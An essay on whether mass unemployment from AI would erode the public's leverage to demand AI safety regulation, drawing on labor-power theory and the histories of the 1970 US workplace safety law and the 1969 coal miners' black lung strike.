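# Would Mass Job Loss Weaken Society's Power to Demand AI Safety?

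## How could losing jobs mean losing a say over AI safety?

AI safety regulation means binding rules that make developers test, limit, secure or withhold AI systems that could cause serious harm. The rules matter most for advanced AI, which is capable enough that its misuse, or a loss of human control over it, could cause a catastrophe. AI companies have a financial reason to fight some of these rules, so getting them may depend on whether anyone can push a government to act. Ordinary people are obvious candidates because, in industrial history, they have gone on strike, built unions and parties, paid the taxes that fund governments, and voted.

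Several economists and AI researchers, and the head of one large AI company, worry that this pressure depends on people doing work that others need. If AI makes most people's work worthless, they may no longer be able to insist on much. For AI safety, the worry is that the public would lose its power to force rules on AI developers before the most dangerous systems arrived.

### Leverage and where it comes from

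Leverage is the loss a group can impose on a firm or government by withholding something it needs, such as work, taxes or votes. Turner and De Fazio, writing about social movements, describe Joseph Luders's model of how such losses work, which he based on the American civil rights movement. In his model, the target of a protest compares what it would lose from continued disruption with what it would lose by giving in, and a movement's chances depend on how large the target thinks each loss would be.

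Mass job loss could make it easier for a government to ignore people. Restricting AI could also become more expensive, because more of the country's growth and tax revenue would come from AI companies. Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, sees some of this already. He writes in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that data centers account for a substantial fraction of US economic growth, which ties the government's political interests to the industry's financial ones.

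People can have leverage without money, status or weapons. Piven (2008), in *Can Power from Below Change the World?*, calls this interdependent power and uses it to explain why people at the bottom of society sometimes win, even though most theories attribute power to resources concentrated at the top, such as wealth, prestige and force. In an interview with the magazine Global Dialogue, Piven gave the example of maids and nannies. If they stay home, the lawyers and accountants who employ them may not get to work either.

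Sociologists who study workers' power often start from a distinction in Wright's *Working-Class Power, Capitalist-Class Interests, and Class Compromise* (2000). Structural power comes from a worker's place in production, which can make them hard to replace or able to halt a whole process. Associational power comes from organizing, through unions and parties that can mobilize money, staff and votes. *The Power Resources Approach* (Schmalz, Ludwig and Webster, 2018) splits structural power further. People with rare skills in a tight labor market have marketplace bargaining power because they can threaten to leave. An assembly line gives its workers workplace bargaining power, because one person stopping can interrupt everyone else's production.

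Both kinds contribute to labor bargaining power, the ability of workers to win concessions because refusing to work would harm their employer or the state. Workers can also use this power against a government through political strikes, which aim to change law or policy rather than the terms of employment. Schmalz and colleagues add that organization can make up for some missing structural power but cannot fully replace it. This limit matters for the argument about AI because a union of people whose work nobody wants would still have members, votes and, for a while, money, but it could not put pressure on anyone by striking.

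### Unemployment and unemployability

Ordinary unemployment already weakens workers, because an employer with many applicants has less to fear from a walkout. But recessions end, and employers start hiring again. Unemployability is a lasting state in which employers do not want a person's work at any livable wage, so the person cannot gain leverage by withholding it.

Past upheavals mostly weakened workers' ability to organize, which is less damaging than ending employers' need for them. Piven and Richard Cloward argued in Monthly Review's *An Exchange* that economic change breaks up workers' organizations and shared understandings while capital continues to depend on labor. The share of US employees who belonged to a union fell from 20.9% in 1980 to 11.9% in 2000, according to Schmalz and colleagues, but American firms still needed workers, who could in principle organize again. The argument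 about AI makes the new claim that firms would stop depending on workers.

Automation short of that point does not make people unemployable, and it can push wages and job numbers either up or down. Autor and Thompson (2026), in *Beyond Job Displacement*, compare two clerical jobs over roughly four decades of computerization. Accounting clerks' wages rose by 39% while their numbers fell by 32%, whereas inventory clerks' wages fell by 13% while their numbers grew by 175%. They attribute the difference to software taking over the simple tasks in accounting but the skilled ones in the stockroom. They also take seriously a scenario in which human labor loses all its scarcity value, which is close to unemployability. But they are highly confident that most adults will still work for a living in 2030, and less sure about 2040 and 2050.

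### The argument in five premises

Spelled out, the argument runs as follows.

1. Mass unemployability arrives before advanced AI does.
2. Unemployability cuts the cost that people can impose through strikes, unions, taxes and votes.
3. That cost is what made governments regulate unwilling industries in the past.
4. Nothing else would supply a comparable cost.
5. People would have used their leverage to demand AI safety.

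If all five premises hold, mass job loss leaves AI developers less regulated than they would otherwise have been. If each premise had an 80% chance of being true and they were independent, the chance that all five are true would be only about 33%. The premises are surely not independent, so this figure only illustrates why it is a mistake to judge the argument by its most plausible premise.

Every version of the argument needs premises 2 and 3, that job loss reduces a pressure on governments and that this pressure was what moved them to act. The other three premises can be loosened somewhat. The one about timing, for example, doesn't require everyone to be unemployable. Autor and Thompson think democracies could reach a crisis while plenty of human work remained, if labor share (the fraction of national income paid to people for work) fell steeply. But some of the damage has to come before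 the dangerous systems arrive, because otherwise job loss can't explain why nobody regulated them in time.

The claim that nothing else would supply leverage is too strong, because a single good substitute would disprove it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, already includes an arrangement meant to give people economic leverage like that of workers who can withhold their labor. The argument is easier to defend if it claims only that substitutes will probably be too weak or too late, and concludes only that regulation becomes less likely. Whether people would have demanded AI safety matters only if the conclusion is about outcomes. If the public never meant to use its power to demand safe AI, it could still lose that power, but the loss would not make AI more dangerous.

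Votes fit premise 2 less well than strikes or taxes do. Workers lose the power to strike almost by definition when nobody wants their work, and they stop paying income tax when they lose their wages. But people who lose their jobs can still vote, and politicians still have to win elections. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, says in a discussion of disempowerment that humans will retain the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. Anyone who thinks job loss would cost the public its say has to explain why those votes would count for less.

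*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) raises the more pessimistic objection that free elections have always coexisted with great inequalities of wealth and power. The paper calls it "simply delusional" to expect democratic institutions to keep AI companies in check. If that is right, the public has little power over the industry to lose, whether or not people keep their jobs. But this view seems too sweeping, since Piven credits striking workers with forcing industrializing countries to build systems of labor protection, and those systems bound unwilling employers.

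Piven's list of victories from below also includes a case that complicates the argument that job loss would weaken the public's leverage over AI. Unemployed workers in Argentina, the *piqueteros*, had no work to withhold, so they blockaded roads and disrupted other people's work. They forced the government to start what Piven describes as the first unemployment subsidies in Latin American history. Winning income support is different from regulating a powerful industry, but the case does show that people can have leverage without jobs.

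### Why votes might count for less

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest attempt to explain how people could keep the vote and still lose influence. It argues that economies, states and cultures broadly produce what people want because people have two kinds of control over them. Explicit control consists of deliberate attempts to steer events, such as voting, boycotting and striking. Implicit control comes from being needed. A government that depends on its citizens for taxes, soldiers and officials has reason to educate them and keep their cooperation whoever wins the election, and its soldiers and police can refuse an order.

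Kulveit and colleagues argue that as AI takes over the work, implicit control fades and explicit control weakens too. Elections might continue while politicians rely on AI systems to draft and interpret laws that few citizens can follow. A state with automated surveillance and policing would have less to fear from protest, and because people would contribute less, it would lose less by rolling back their rights. Firms and governments replace people because their rivals do, and the money earned this way buys political influence, which clears the way for more replacement. This can happen without any AI system seeking power and without a sudden leap in capability. Kulveit and colleagues think the end state could be irreversible and could even lead to human extinction.

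The argument is conceptual, and the paper acknowledges a difficulty with it, which is that implicit control is hard to recognize because nobody has ever seen a society without it. That explains why people might overlook the danger, but it also means nobody can say how much of a government's responsiveness comes from needing its people and how much comes from having to face them in elections.

Drago and Laine reach a similar conclusion by looking at incentives in their essay series *The Intelligence Curse* (2025). They argue that powerful actors (states, corporations and large bureaucracies) care about ordinary people for two reasons. People bring in a return, usually as taxes or profits, and they affect whether those actors stay in power, through votes or credible threats. AI that replaces labor removes the return, so companies stop hiring and states lose their economic reason to pay for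 schools or a safety net. Parents will still want human teachers, they argue, but nobody powerful will have a reason to fund the school. The name adapts the "resource curse" of rentier states, which live mainly on income such as oil revenue rather than taxes on their people's work.

Job loss doesn't remove the other reason, at least in a democracy. Drago and Laine nearly concede this when they call democracy a likely precondition for breaking the curse. Their prediction is therefore most plausible for autocracies, since in democracies it would also require something like the erosion that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

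Autor and Thompson offer a different reason to expect that erosion. Democratic legitimacy, they argue, rests partly on a perception that citizens contribute to the economy as well as benefit from it. In the United States, they note, lawmakers already treat working-age adults without jobs as less deserving and subject them to punitive restrictions. If most voters were seen as claimants, a country might not stay a democracy for long. Bell and Korinek (2024), in *AI's economic peril to democracy*, focus on inequality instead. They argue that elite influence, corruption and public discontent all grow if the gains from AI go to a few people. A weakened democracy is then less able to tax and redistribute, which makes the inequality worse.

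These accounts differ on what money could fix. Generous payments to everyone would ease the inequality that worries Bell and Korinek, but would do little for Autor and Thompson's problem, since receiving a payment from the state is what marks someone as a claimant. Kulveit and colleagues think payments could even backfire by giving the state economic leverage over the people who live on them. Amodei shares the underlying concern, writing that democracy's implicit social contract may stop working if the economy no longer needs the population.

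### From democracy in general to AI safety

Almost all of this writing is about democracy or welfare in general. Kulveit and colleagues come closest to discussing AI safety regulation. They mention that unions lose leverage when AI can do the work and, separately, that AI companies have an incentive to oppose some regulation. But they treat disempowerment as the catastrophe itself, whereas in the argument about AI safety it is a cause of some other catastrophe, brought about by a dangerous system that nobody could force its developer to fix.

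That step needs a separate argument, because safety is unlike schools and pensions. A government that no longer needs its population saves money by closing schools, but it gains nothing from an AI system running out of control, since the catastrophe would also harm the people in government. Self-interest could therefore produce some AI safety regulation without public pressure. The best reply is probably that officials and company owners may misjudge the danger, or may accept a risk to everybody in return for profits that go mostly to them. Some harms, such as a cyberattack on hospitals, would also fall largely on other people. Public leverage matters most when decision-makers would profit from a risk that falls mainly on others.

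The effect on AI safety also depends on what people would demand, because measures that protect jobs don't always make AI safer. A law requiring firms to keep human staff in their accounts departments has no effect on whether an AI model can help someone build a weapon, and a law requiring developers to test models for weapons knowledge doesn't stop firms from automating their accounts. The two aims can also conflict. Testing makes AI systems more trustworthy, and employers will hand more work to systems they trust. Workers who bargain for a share of AI profits to replace their wages gain a reason to oppose any rule that would cut those profits. Other measures would serve both aims, such as a general slowdown in AI development or a requirement that people supervise AI in places like power stations.

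It is unclear what an angry public would demand. *AI's Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* (2026) reports that many people fear losing their jobs to AI while a majority seems optimistic about its overall impact, though answers vary by age group and by how the survey frames the question. Amodei complains that much of the backlash against AI is about things that are not real problems, such as water use by data centers, and that proposed remedies such as data center bans would miss the real concerns. Such bans would hurt his company, so he is not a disinterested judge. Still, a public that kept all its leverage could use it to demand severance pay and oppose local construction, and leave the testing of advanced AI to the companies that build it.

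## Did workers' pressure win the workplace safety laws?

Premise 3 is that governments regulated unwilling industries because people had leverage. Workplace safety should be the best case for this premise, because the workers in danger could stop work over it. If their pressure did little to win safety laws, there is little reason to expect such pressure to decide how AI is regulated.

In November 1909 about 20,000 New York garment workers, most of them young immigrant women, went on strike for higher pay, shorter hours and recognition of their union. Many shops settled, but the Triangle Waist Company refused to recognize the union, and its employees went back to work without a contract. On March 25, 1911, a fire at the Triangle factory killed 146 people, many of whom could not escape because a locked door blocked the stairs. Within months the state set up a commission to investigate factories,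 and over the next few years the legislature passed about three dozen laws on matters such as fire exits, sprinklers, sanitation and working hours.

The strike won contracts and union members, but the laws were passed because of public grief over the fire. The strike probably helped to get them passed, though. The president of the American Federation of Labor sat on the commission, and so did the head of the New York Women's Trade Union League, which had supported the strikers. The Democratic party machine in New York City also wanted immigrant votes, though not the strikers' own, since women in the state could not vote until 1917.

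Other disasters produced much less. MacLaury's *The Job Safety Law of 1970* describes an explosion that killed 362 coal miners at Monongah, West Virginia, in 1907. The explosion shocked the country, and three years later Congress responded by creating a Bureau of Mines to promote safety. State laws like New York's were also limited, because legislatures often gave inspectors too little money and states with strict rules tended to lose industry to states with lax ones.

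### The Act of 1970

The Occupational Safety and Health Act put federal safety rules on almost every private employer in the United States. It covered more than 55 million workers in 4.1 million workplaces, according to *The Origins of the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970* (Donnelly, 1982). Employers had to follow standards issued by the Secretary of Labor and had a general duty to keep workplaces free of recognized hazards likely to cause death or serious injury. For toxic substances, the Secretary had to choose the standard that best ensured, as far as feasible, that no worker would suffer material harm to their health over a working life. Most violations carried fines of up to $1,000, and willful or repeated ones up to $10,000. An employer whose willful violation killed a worker could go to prison for six months.

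The law gave workers the right to call in an inspector, accompany the inspection and appeal some decisions, and it forbade employers to punish them for doing so. Noble stresses in *Liberalism at Work* that these protections did not depend on a worker's income, occupation or union membership, so people with no bargaining power got the same legal minimum as steelworkers.

The workplace safety law took three years to pass. President Lyndon Johnson proposed a bill in January 1968, but the US Chamber of Commerce campaigned against it and it never came to a vote. Richard Nixon offered a weaker version in 1969, which would have let an independent five-person board set standards. According to MacLaury, the Chamber then backed Nixon's bill, partly because it had concluded that some law was inevitable. Unions wanted the Labor Department in charge because they expected it to be friendlier than a board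 of experts.

The outcome was close. In late 1970 Nixon's version came within two votes of passing the Senate, which then settled on a compromise that left the Labor Department setting standards. The House passed a bill much closer to Nixon's. But liberal Democratic chairmen picked the members of the committee that reconciled the two bills, and the committee adopted the Senate version almost unchanged. Nixon signed it on December 29.

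Noble lists four late concessions by unions. They gave up guaranteed pay for workers who walked off a hazardous job, and the Secretary of Labor's authority to shut down a dangerous plant without going to court. They also gave up the requirement that the Labor Department hold an election in non-union workplaces to choose the employee who accompanied the inspector, and they accepted an independent commission to hear employers' appeals. The concession on pay mattered most for workers' leverage, because guaranteed pay would have let them refuse dangerous work without losing wages. The Act instead gave them the right to complain to the government.

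Donnelly thinks business drastically weakened the law. Noble thinks employers had to accept a program they had rejected outright in 1968. Noble's view is more convincing, because the final Act included rights for workers that Johnson's original bill lacked, and each new Republican proposal conceded more than the last.

### Angry workers and anxious politicians

Donnelly begins by ruling out the usual explanations for the Act. Accidents killed 14,200 American workers in 1967, but they had killed an estimated 20,000 a year in the 1920s without prompting any such law. The death rate fell from 21 to 19 per 100,000 workers between 1960 and 1967. The press paid little attention until after Labor Department lawyers drafted the bill in 1967. The New York Times ran seven articles on the subject that year, 53 in 1968 and 111 in 1969. Too few people mentioned workplace conditions in Gallup's polls of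 the 1960s for Gallup to report them as a public concern. Donnelly also finds that environmentalists had often been at odds with workers before the Act, because they were willing to close polluting plants even if workers lost their jobs.

Union leaders also gave safety little priority. In 1964 the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, sent both parties a 24-page platform with 11 sentences on worker safety, on page 22. Only 5% of the major union contracts in a 1963–64 government sample provided for unions and managers to cooperate on safety. Safety accounted for at most 1.6% of strikes in any year of the 1960s.

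Donnelly credits ordinary workers, who were rebelling against both their employers and their union leaders. In June 1965, 12,000 truck drivers in the Philadelphia area walked out after one company fired four men for refusing to unload a truck in conditions they considered dangerous. It was a wildcat strike, one begun without the union's authorization. The drivers ignored a court order and their union president, Jimmy Hoffa. After about a week, the city's four largest food chains were within a day of closing. In February 1967, General Motors fired two workers at its plant in Mansfield, Ohio, in a dispute that grew out of safety complaints. The firings set off a walkout that reached 133,000 workers. National union officials told the local leaders that the timing was bad because they were about to bargain over salaries and profit-sharing.

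These workers had structural power, but it is less clear how much they cared about safety. Donnelly uses the 1.6% figure to show that union leaders neglected safety, but it is a share of all strikes, which should include wildcats, so it may reflect workers' priorities too. He could reply that the government's statisticians sorted each strike by its main cause, and that safety was often mixed with speed-ups and unsettled grievances. That seems plausible, and Noble cites a 1969 University of Michigan survey in which hazards topped the list of problems that production workers rated "sizable" or "great". But if safety was mixed with other grievances, nobody can say how much of the unrest was about safety.

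Donnelly attributes the timing of Washington's action to the coming presidential election as well as to strikes, which don't explain it on their own. From late 1966, polls showed the leading Republicans beating Johnson. George Wallace, the segregationist governor, might run and take more of Johnson's voters, and the Vietnam War was driving liberals away. That made union members' votes crucial. In August 1967 the head of the Democratic National Committee warned that the party was in danger of losing rank-and-file workers, who no longer followed their leaders' endorsements. Five months later Johnson abruptly announced the safety bill. His Secretary of Labor had learned only days before that it would be a main part of the year's program. When Johnson dropped out of the race, the bill lost its priority.

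Nixon had similar reasons to want a law. He was courting blue-collar voters, including the Teamsters, the truck drivers' union whose members had shut down Philadelphia's food deliveries. Opposing a safety law would have been at odds with that effort, especially once the Democrats had reintroduced theirs. In 1972, 56% of union members voted for him.

This is good but circumstantial evidence of a motive. Donnelly quotes nobody in either administration who connects the bill to the wildcat strikes. The closest statement is a complaint from a business lobby, the Southern States Industrial Council, which called the bill an "obvious election year effort". The timing is also imperfect, because Johnson had told labor reporters in May 1966 that something must be done about the effects of work on health, several months before the polls turned against him.

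### The people who wrote the bill

Noble traces the bill's origins to the White House. In 1966 Johnson's domestic policy adviser, Joseph Califano, asked government departments for ideas on preventing accidents. He wanted "quality-of-life" issues to take into the next election, alongside consumer safety and pollution, and he picked occupational safety from the Labor Department's long list. Regulation suited an administration short of money, because employers would pay most of the cost. Noble calls Johnson's efforts decisive in getting the issue onto the national agenda, and says the president had to work hard to interest the unions in it.

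Noble still thinks the unrest mattered, because it created an opportunity for a handful of activists, the most important of whom were three union staff members. George Taylor, an AFL-CIO economist, helped organize a government task force whose 1965 report called for a large federal program on workers' health. The Surgeon General rejected the report, but it shaped later debate. Anthony Mazzocchi of the Oil, Chemical and Atomic Workers publicized hazards to the union's members and built links with environmentalists. John Sheehan lobbied Congress for the Steelworkers.

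Their leaders were slow to follow. Noble says the AFL-CIO did not make safety its first priority until 1970, when a bill was certain to pass. But in MacLaury's account, the federation's president, George Meany, led a long list of union witnesses for Johnson's bill in 1968. These accounts can both be true if Meany was willing to testify for a bill but not to use much of his political influence to get it passed, which fits the rest of Noble's account.

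The clearest link between angry workers and the law is I. W. Abel, the Steelworkers' president. He had unseated his predecessor in 1965 by appealing to discontented members, but then disappointed them, and a little-known staff lawyer won more than 40% of the vote against him. Abel needed a cause, and according to Noble he chose safety. He put the union's money and staff behind the bill, brought busloads of workers to Washington to lobby, and made sure the whole membership heard about it. He also controlled the AFL-CIO's industrial union department, which let him commit the federation's resources.

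That support decided how strong the law would be. AFL-CIO officials had helped write one of Nixon's compromise bills and then recommended it, and Noble reports that only Sheehan's opposition stopped Democrats on the House committee from accepting it. (MacLaury, however, describes labor as resisting every compromise.) The consumer advocate Ralph Nader was also willing to keep the program out of the Labor Department in return for stronger rights for workers to take part in enforcement, but the Steelworkers refused that deal too. A coalition of more than a hundred labor, consumer, religious and environmental groups supported reform, but it would probably have settled for less without the Steelworkers.

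Employers made mistakes that helped the unions. Noble argues that the Chamber of Commerce denied there was a problem when it could have offered a mild program of its own, and that no organization could negotiate for business as a whole. The 1969 coal strike, which helped win a separate mine safety law, also kept Congress's attention on workplace safety. Workers' pressure looks necessary, at least for a law this strong, but with so many causes and a two-vote margin in the Senate, nobody can say it would have been enough by itself.

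But the pressure worked somewhat differently from how the argument about AI assumes. Neither Donnelly nor Noble describes a political strike for the Act. The walkouts cost employers money, but it isn't clear that they cost the federal government much. Johnson and Nixon feared losing votes, and Abel feared losing the union presidency. People without jobs would still have their votes, but they would find it much harder to replace the union, with its dues, its contested elections and a lobbyist who could turn down a weak deal. They would also lack the daily experience of danger that made safety matter to these voters.

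### Enforcing the law without a union

The Act created the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which has always been small. Weil (2004) notes in *Individual Rights and Collective Agents* that OSHA had never employed more than 1,500 inspectors and was responsible for 6.5 million workplaces. The chance that a given workplace would be inspected in any year was well below one in a thousand. Enforcement therefore relies heavily on workers' complaints.

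Weil explains why workers on their own complain too rarely. A worker who calls an inspector has to learn the rules and may be fired for calling, while everyone in the workplace shares the benefit. So a lone worker will tolerate conditions much worse than those that would make a complaint worthwhile for the workforce as a whole. A union can weigh the benefit to all its members, learn the rules once for everyone and protect the person who speaks up.

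The data fit this explanation. According to a summary by the Economic Policy Institute, a pro-labor think tank, Weil's 1991 studies found that workers' complaints were up to 45% more likely to trigger an inspection in unionized factories than in non-union ones. Inspections that OSHA planned itself were up to 15% more likely in unionized factories. Inspections there also lasted longer and led to larger penalties.

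In *Effects of Union Certification on Workplace-Safety Enforcement*, Sojourner and Yang found that when a union won a vote to represent the staff, the workplace had more inspections, more violations cited and higher penalties as a result. Dangerous factories may attract both unions and inspectors, so they compared workplaces where the union narrowly won with workplaces where it narrowly lost, using elections from 1985 to 2009. The two groups should be alike in most other ways. The data failed one check on this method, since the distribution of vote shares should have been smooth across the 50% line but was not. However, the two groups looked alike before the elections.

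More enforcement does not necessarily reduce injuries. Sojourner and Yang cite a 2018 paper by Li, Rohlin and Singleton that used the same kind of comparison with better accident data and found no effect on accident rates, possibly because only about half of newly certified unions ever sign a first contract, so many may be too weak to change how a factory runs.

In 1991 Oregon began requiring employers to set up safety committees, an attempt to provide by law some of what a union does. Weil (1999) compared OSHA inspections in the two years before and after the change, and found that enforcement strengthened considerably in union workplaces but only slightly in others. This suggests that a legal right cannot easily replace organization, and it supports the claim in premise 4 that substitutes for leverage would be weak. However, the study covers only one state and one kind of committee.

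### Fewer members, fewer rules

Union density, the percentage of employees who belong to a union, was already falling when the Act passed. It had peaked in private firms in 1953.

| Year | Private-sector union density |
|---|---|
| 1953 | 35.7% |
| 1970 | 29.1% |
| 1983 | 16.5% |
| 2000 | 9.0% |
| 2019 | 6.2% |
| 2025 | 5.9% |

The figures up to 2019 come from the Economic Policy Institute's *U.S. private-sector union membership rate, 1929–2019*, which switches from union financial reports to household surveys in 1973, so small changes around that date mean little. The latest figure comes from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Union Members — 2025* (2026). Government employees are far more unionized, at 32.9%. Including them raises the rate for all employees to 10.0%, about half the 1983 rate of 20.1%.

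New safety rules became rarer too. Claims Journal (2012), an insurance trade publication, counted 47 in the 1980s and 1990s and 11 from 2000 to April 2012, a drop from more than two a year to about one. OSHA had been studying silica dust, which causes lung disease and cancer, since 1974 but still had not proposed a new rule in 2012.

The decline of unions does not closely match the timing of the slowdown in OSHA's rulemaking. The share of private-sector workers in unions fell by more than half between 1980 and 1999, while OSHA was still issuing rules at the faster pace. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the delays in *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012). Experts and officials cited in the report blamed extra procedural requirements, shifting priorities and strict review by the courts. Weaker unions may still have contributed, though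 nobody has shown that they did. Business groups brought legal challenges that slowed the rules down, and unions had less strength to push the other way.

The Act is still in force, although the share of private-sector workers in unions is about a fifth of what it was in 1970. Its enforcement, however, has weakened. According to Georgetown University's summary of the AFL-CIO's 2026 report on job safety, OSHA has 5.0 inspectors per million workers, the lowest figure in at least 45 years. Common Dreams quotes the same report as saying that over 35 years the number of OSHA inspectors fell by 16% while the number of workers OSHA covers rose by 44%. The AFL-CIO wants more inspectors, so it has a reason to stress the shortage. If AI safety followed the same course, a law passed while people had leverage could remain in force after they lost it, but its enforcement would weaken and its standards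 would fall out of date. GAO found that OSHA took an average of more than seven years to issue a standard between 1981 and 2010, and an AI standard that took that long would describe systems that were no longer used.

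## What happened to mine safety after machines replaced most miners?

The workers behind the 1970 Act had jobs that employers needed to fill. Coal mining is a harder test of the argument about AI, and probably the closest historical parallel, because machines had already replaced most American coal miners by the time the union won its strongest safety law in 1969.

### The union's bargain over machines

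In early 1950 about 372,000 members of the United Mine Workers were on strike, the country's coal stocks were almost gone, and President Harry Truman was threatening to seize the mines. The strike ended that March with a contract that raised pay and increased mine operators' payments into the union's welfare fund from 20 to 30 cents per ton of coal. In January 1951 the union's president, John L. Lewis, and the head of the operators' association amended the contract after ten days of secret talks. Miners got another $1.60 a day without a strike. In return, according to Price's *The Impact of the Mechanization of the Coal Mining Industry* (2008), Lewis promised that the union would stop opposing mechanization. The published contract did not include this promise, and Lewis left it out of his letter to the members.

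Lewis had long preferred sharing the gains from machines to fighting their introduction. His biographers write that he would rather have had 200,000 well-paid miners than 500,000 destitute ones. Tony Boyle, the second union president after him, told a Senate committee in 1969 that American coal mining would have disappeared without machines. The welfare fund may have given the union another reason to accept machines, because operators paid into it for each ton of coal they sold, regardless of how many miners they employed. A union that negotiated a share of AI profits would have a similar reason to accept job losses.

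The most important machine was the continuous miner, which cut coal from the seam and loaded it in one operation. It was widely used by the late 1950s. In *Coal Mechanization and Migration from McDowell County, West Virginia, 1932-1970*, Mark Myers (2001) writes that it caused more unemployment in the industry than any other invention. Price's figures for West Virginia, mostly from the state's official yearbook, show how quickly the jobs disappeared.

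| Year | Coal miners employed in West Virginia |
|---|---|
| 1940 | 130,457 |
| 1950 | 119,568 |
| 1968 | 41,573 |
| 1978 | 62,982 |
| 1997 | 18,165 |
| 2003 | 14,871 |

Weaker demand for coal explains some of the early job losses. But West Virginia's coal output fell by only about 17% between 1950 and 1960, while mining jobs fell by nearly 60%, so the average miner was producing about twice as much. In 1997 the state mined more coal than ever before, over 181 million tons, with less than a sixth of the miners it had in 1950.

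### Dust and disease

The continuous miner also filled the air underground with more dust. Breathing it for years causes the lung scarring that miners call black lung. Britain recognized the disease as grounds for compensation in 1943, but most American doctors still thought "miner's asthma" was a normal and fairly harmless result of the job. One county medical society in West Virginia called it "a condition compatible with reasonable health". In 1968 a heart specialist, I. E. Buff, told the governor that only four miners in the state's history had received compensation for it.

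The union did little about the disease. From 1942 onward, miners at union conventions asked their leaders to take it up, but the leaders ignored or sidetracked them until 1968, according to *Black Lung Movement* in e-WV, the state's online encyclopedia. In *Digging Our Own Graves*, Smith (2020) argues that the amount of disease depended on the relative power of miners and operators as well as on the dust. In her account, the union's pact with the larger operators let mechanization proceed unimpeded, and disease and unemployment followed.

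This history counts against premise 5, that people would have used their leverage to demand safety. For almost twenty years, one of the strongest unions in the country could stop the coal supply, and its leaders used that power mainly for wages and benefits.

### Twenty-three days in 1969

Before dawn on November 20, 1968, an explosion at a mine near Farmington, West Virginia, killed 78 men. The governor said such explosions were a hazard of being a miner. Tony Boyle, president of the United Mine Workers, stood in front of the smoking mine and praised the company on national television for its record of cooperating with the union on safety.

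Buff and two other doctors had been touring the coalfields to talk about black lung, and a small group of miners formed the Black Lung Association. The miners hired a lawyer to draft a state compensation bill. In January 1969 thousands of people came to a rally for the bill in Charleston, the state capital. Three days later a district president of the union forbade local branches to give the association money and warned that miners who joined it could be expelled.

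According to Nyden's *Rank-and-File Rebellions in the Coalfields, 1964-80*, a miner emptied the water out of his lunch pail on February 18 as the day shift at one mine was about to go underground. By custom, union miners would not go in to work after someone had done this, so the whole shift went home. They said they wanted the legislature to pass the black lung bill. Fourteen nearby mines shut the next day, and by the end of the week 12,000 men were on strike.

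The legislature gave in gradually. On February 26 a committee produced a weak bill, and miners at the capitol turned down the governor's offer of a special session on the matter. Two days later the House of Delegates passed a much stronger version by 94 votes to 1, and the one opponent then changed his vote. When the state Senate took up the bill on March 5, about 40,000 of West Virginia's 43,000 miners were on strike, illegally and against their union leaders' wishes. The Senate passed a weaker bill, but on March 8 both houses agreed on something close to the House version. The miners stayed out until the governor signed it on March 12. The law set dust limits and created a state fund to compensate miners with the disease.

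This strike was fully political. The miners had no dispute with their employers over pay, and they went back to work when a law passed. The campaign for the 1970 Act never had a strike of this kind.

### The federal law

The Federal Coal Mine Health and Safety Act followed on December 30, 1969. It required four inspections a year at every underground mine and two at every surface mine. Inspectors could close a mine when they found a life-threatening hazard. Every violation carried a fine, and willful violations carried criminal penalties. The Act also limited the dust miners could breathe and set up federal benefits for miners disabled by black lung and for the widows of miners killed by it. Smith estimates that about half a million miners and widows have received these benefits.

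*Federal Coal Mine and Safety Act of 1969*, a short history by the Mine Safety and Health Administration, which now inspects mines, calls the 1969 law the toughest worker safety law of its time. It was tougher than the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970, under which the government had to go to court to close a dangerous workplace. The 1969 law gave a few hundred thousand miners at most better protection than almost all other workers had.

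It is uncertain how much of this was due to the strike. Nyden says that the threat of a bigger wildcat strike across several states helped persuade Congress. MSHA's history instead credits the Farmington explosion and growing awareness of black lung. The strike and the explosion probably both mattered, but for different parts of the law. Even without a strike, the explosion would have given Congress a reason to require more frequent mine inspections. But it had no obvious connection to black lung, which takes years to develop and became a national issue because of the strike.

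The number of coal miners killed in accidents fell from 260 in 1970 to 16 in 2014. MSHA credits the Act, although some of the decline must come from changes in how companies mined coal and how many miners they needed.

### Why 40,000 miners were enough

Mechanization had cut the number of miners by two thirds, but those who remained still had structural power because nobody could dig West Virginia's coal without them. Each miner's power had even grown, since each now produced more coal and the operators lost more money when one stayed home. Coal also generated about half of America's electricity, so a long strike would soon have hurt people far from the state.

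The miners' ability to organize also mattered, even though the union's leaders opposed the strike. The custom of the emptied lunch pail let a walkout spread without anyone in charge. Robert Payne, a disabled miner who led some of the later protests, said of the strike that "everybody was responsible for it."

The strike's timing also helped. West Virginia had 50 percent more miners in 1978 than in 1968, so the strike came near the start of a recovery, when operators would soon need more workers. A strike in 1960, in the middle of the layoffs, might have gone differently. This makes the case somewhat less reassuring for workers facing AI, who may have to act while employers are still cutting jobs.

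### A weaker union and a returning disease

The miners' movement later won control of the union. Boyle lost the presidency in 1972 to Arnold Miller, a disabled miner and former head of the Black Lung Association. Boyle later went to prison for ordering the murder of an earlier challenger. Wildcat strikes continued through the 1970s, including one in 1976 that involved 120,000 miners.

After 1980 the miners' position weakened. West Virginia's mines laid off more than 18,000 people between 1982 and 1983, nearly a third of the workforce. A. T. Massey, a large coal company, campaigned to keep the union out of new mines and break it in existing ones. More of the country's coal came from surface mines, which are much less likely to be unionized, so a strike underground in Appalachia threatened less of the supply. Even among underground mines, the unionized share fell from 18.4% in 1993 to 8.9%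 in 2010. Smith writes that miners now work non-union in southern West Virginia, where anyone crossing a picket line once risked assault.

*Appalachia's black lung rates highest in nearly 50 years* (Berkes and Hicks, 2026) reports that black lung has returned to the rates of the 1970s. Mining experts blame silica dust, which is now more common in mines. It comes from rock, and miners cut through more rock as the thick coal seams run out. Smith says some miners now fall ill in their thirties. She also blames the thin seams, along with operators' demands for high output and miners' lack of bargaining power to resist them. Geology alone could explain much of the increase in silica, but it can't explain why companies and regulators let miners breathe it. Smith's explanation is more persuasive on that point.

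### Two disasters and one new law

In January 2006 an explosion at the Sago mine in West Virginia killed 12 miners. Two more fatal accidents followed that winter and spring, and by June Congress had passed the MINER Act. The act raised fines and required mines to store emergency air underground, install equipment for finding and contacting trapped miners, and keep rescue teams closer.

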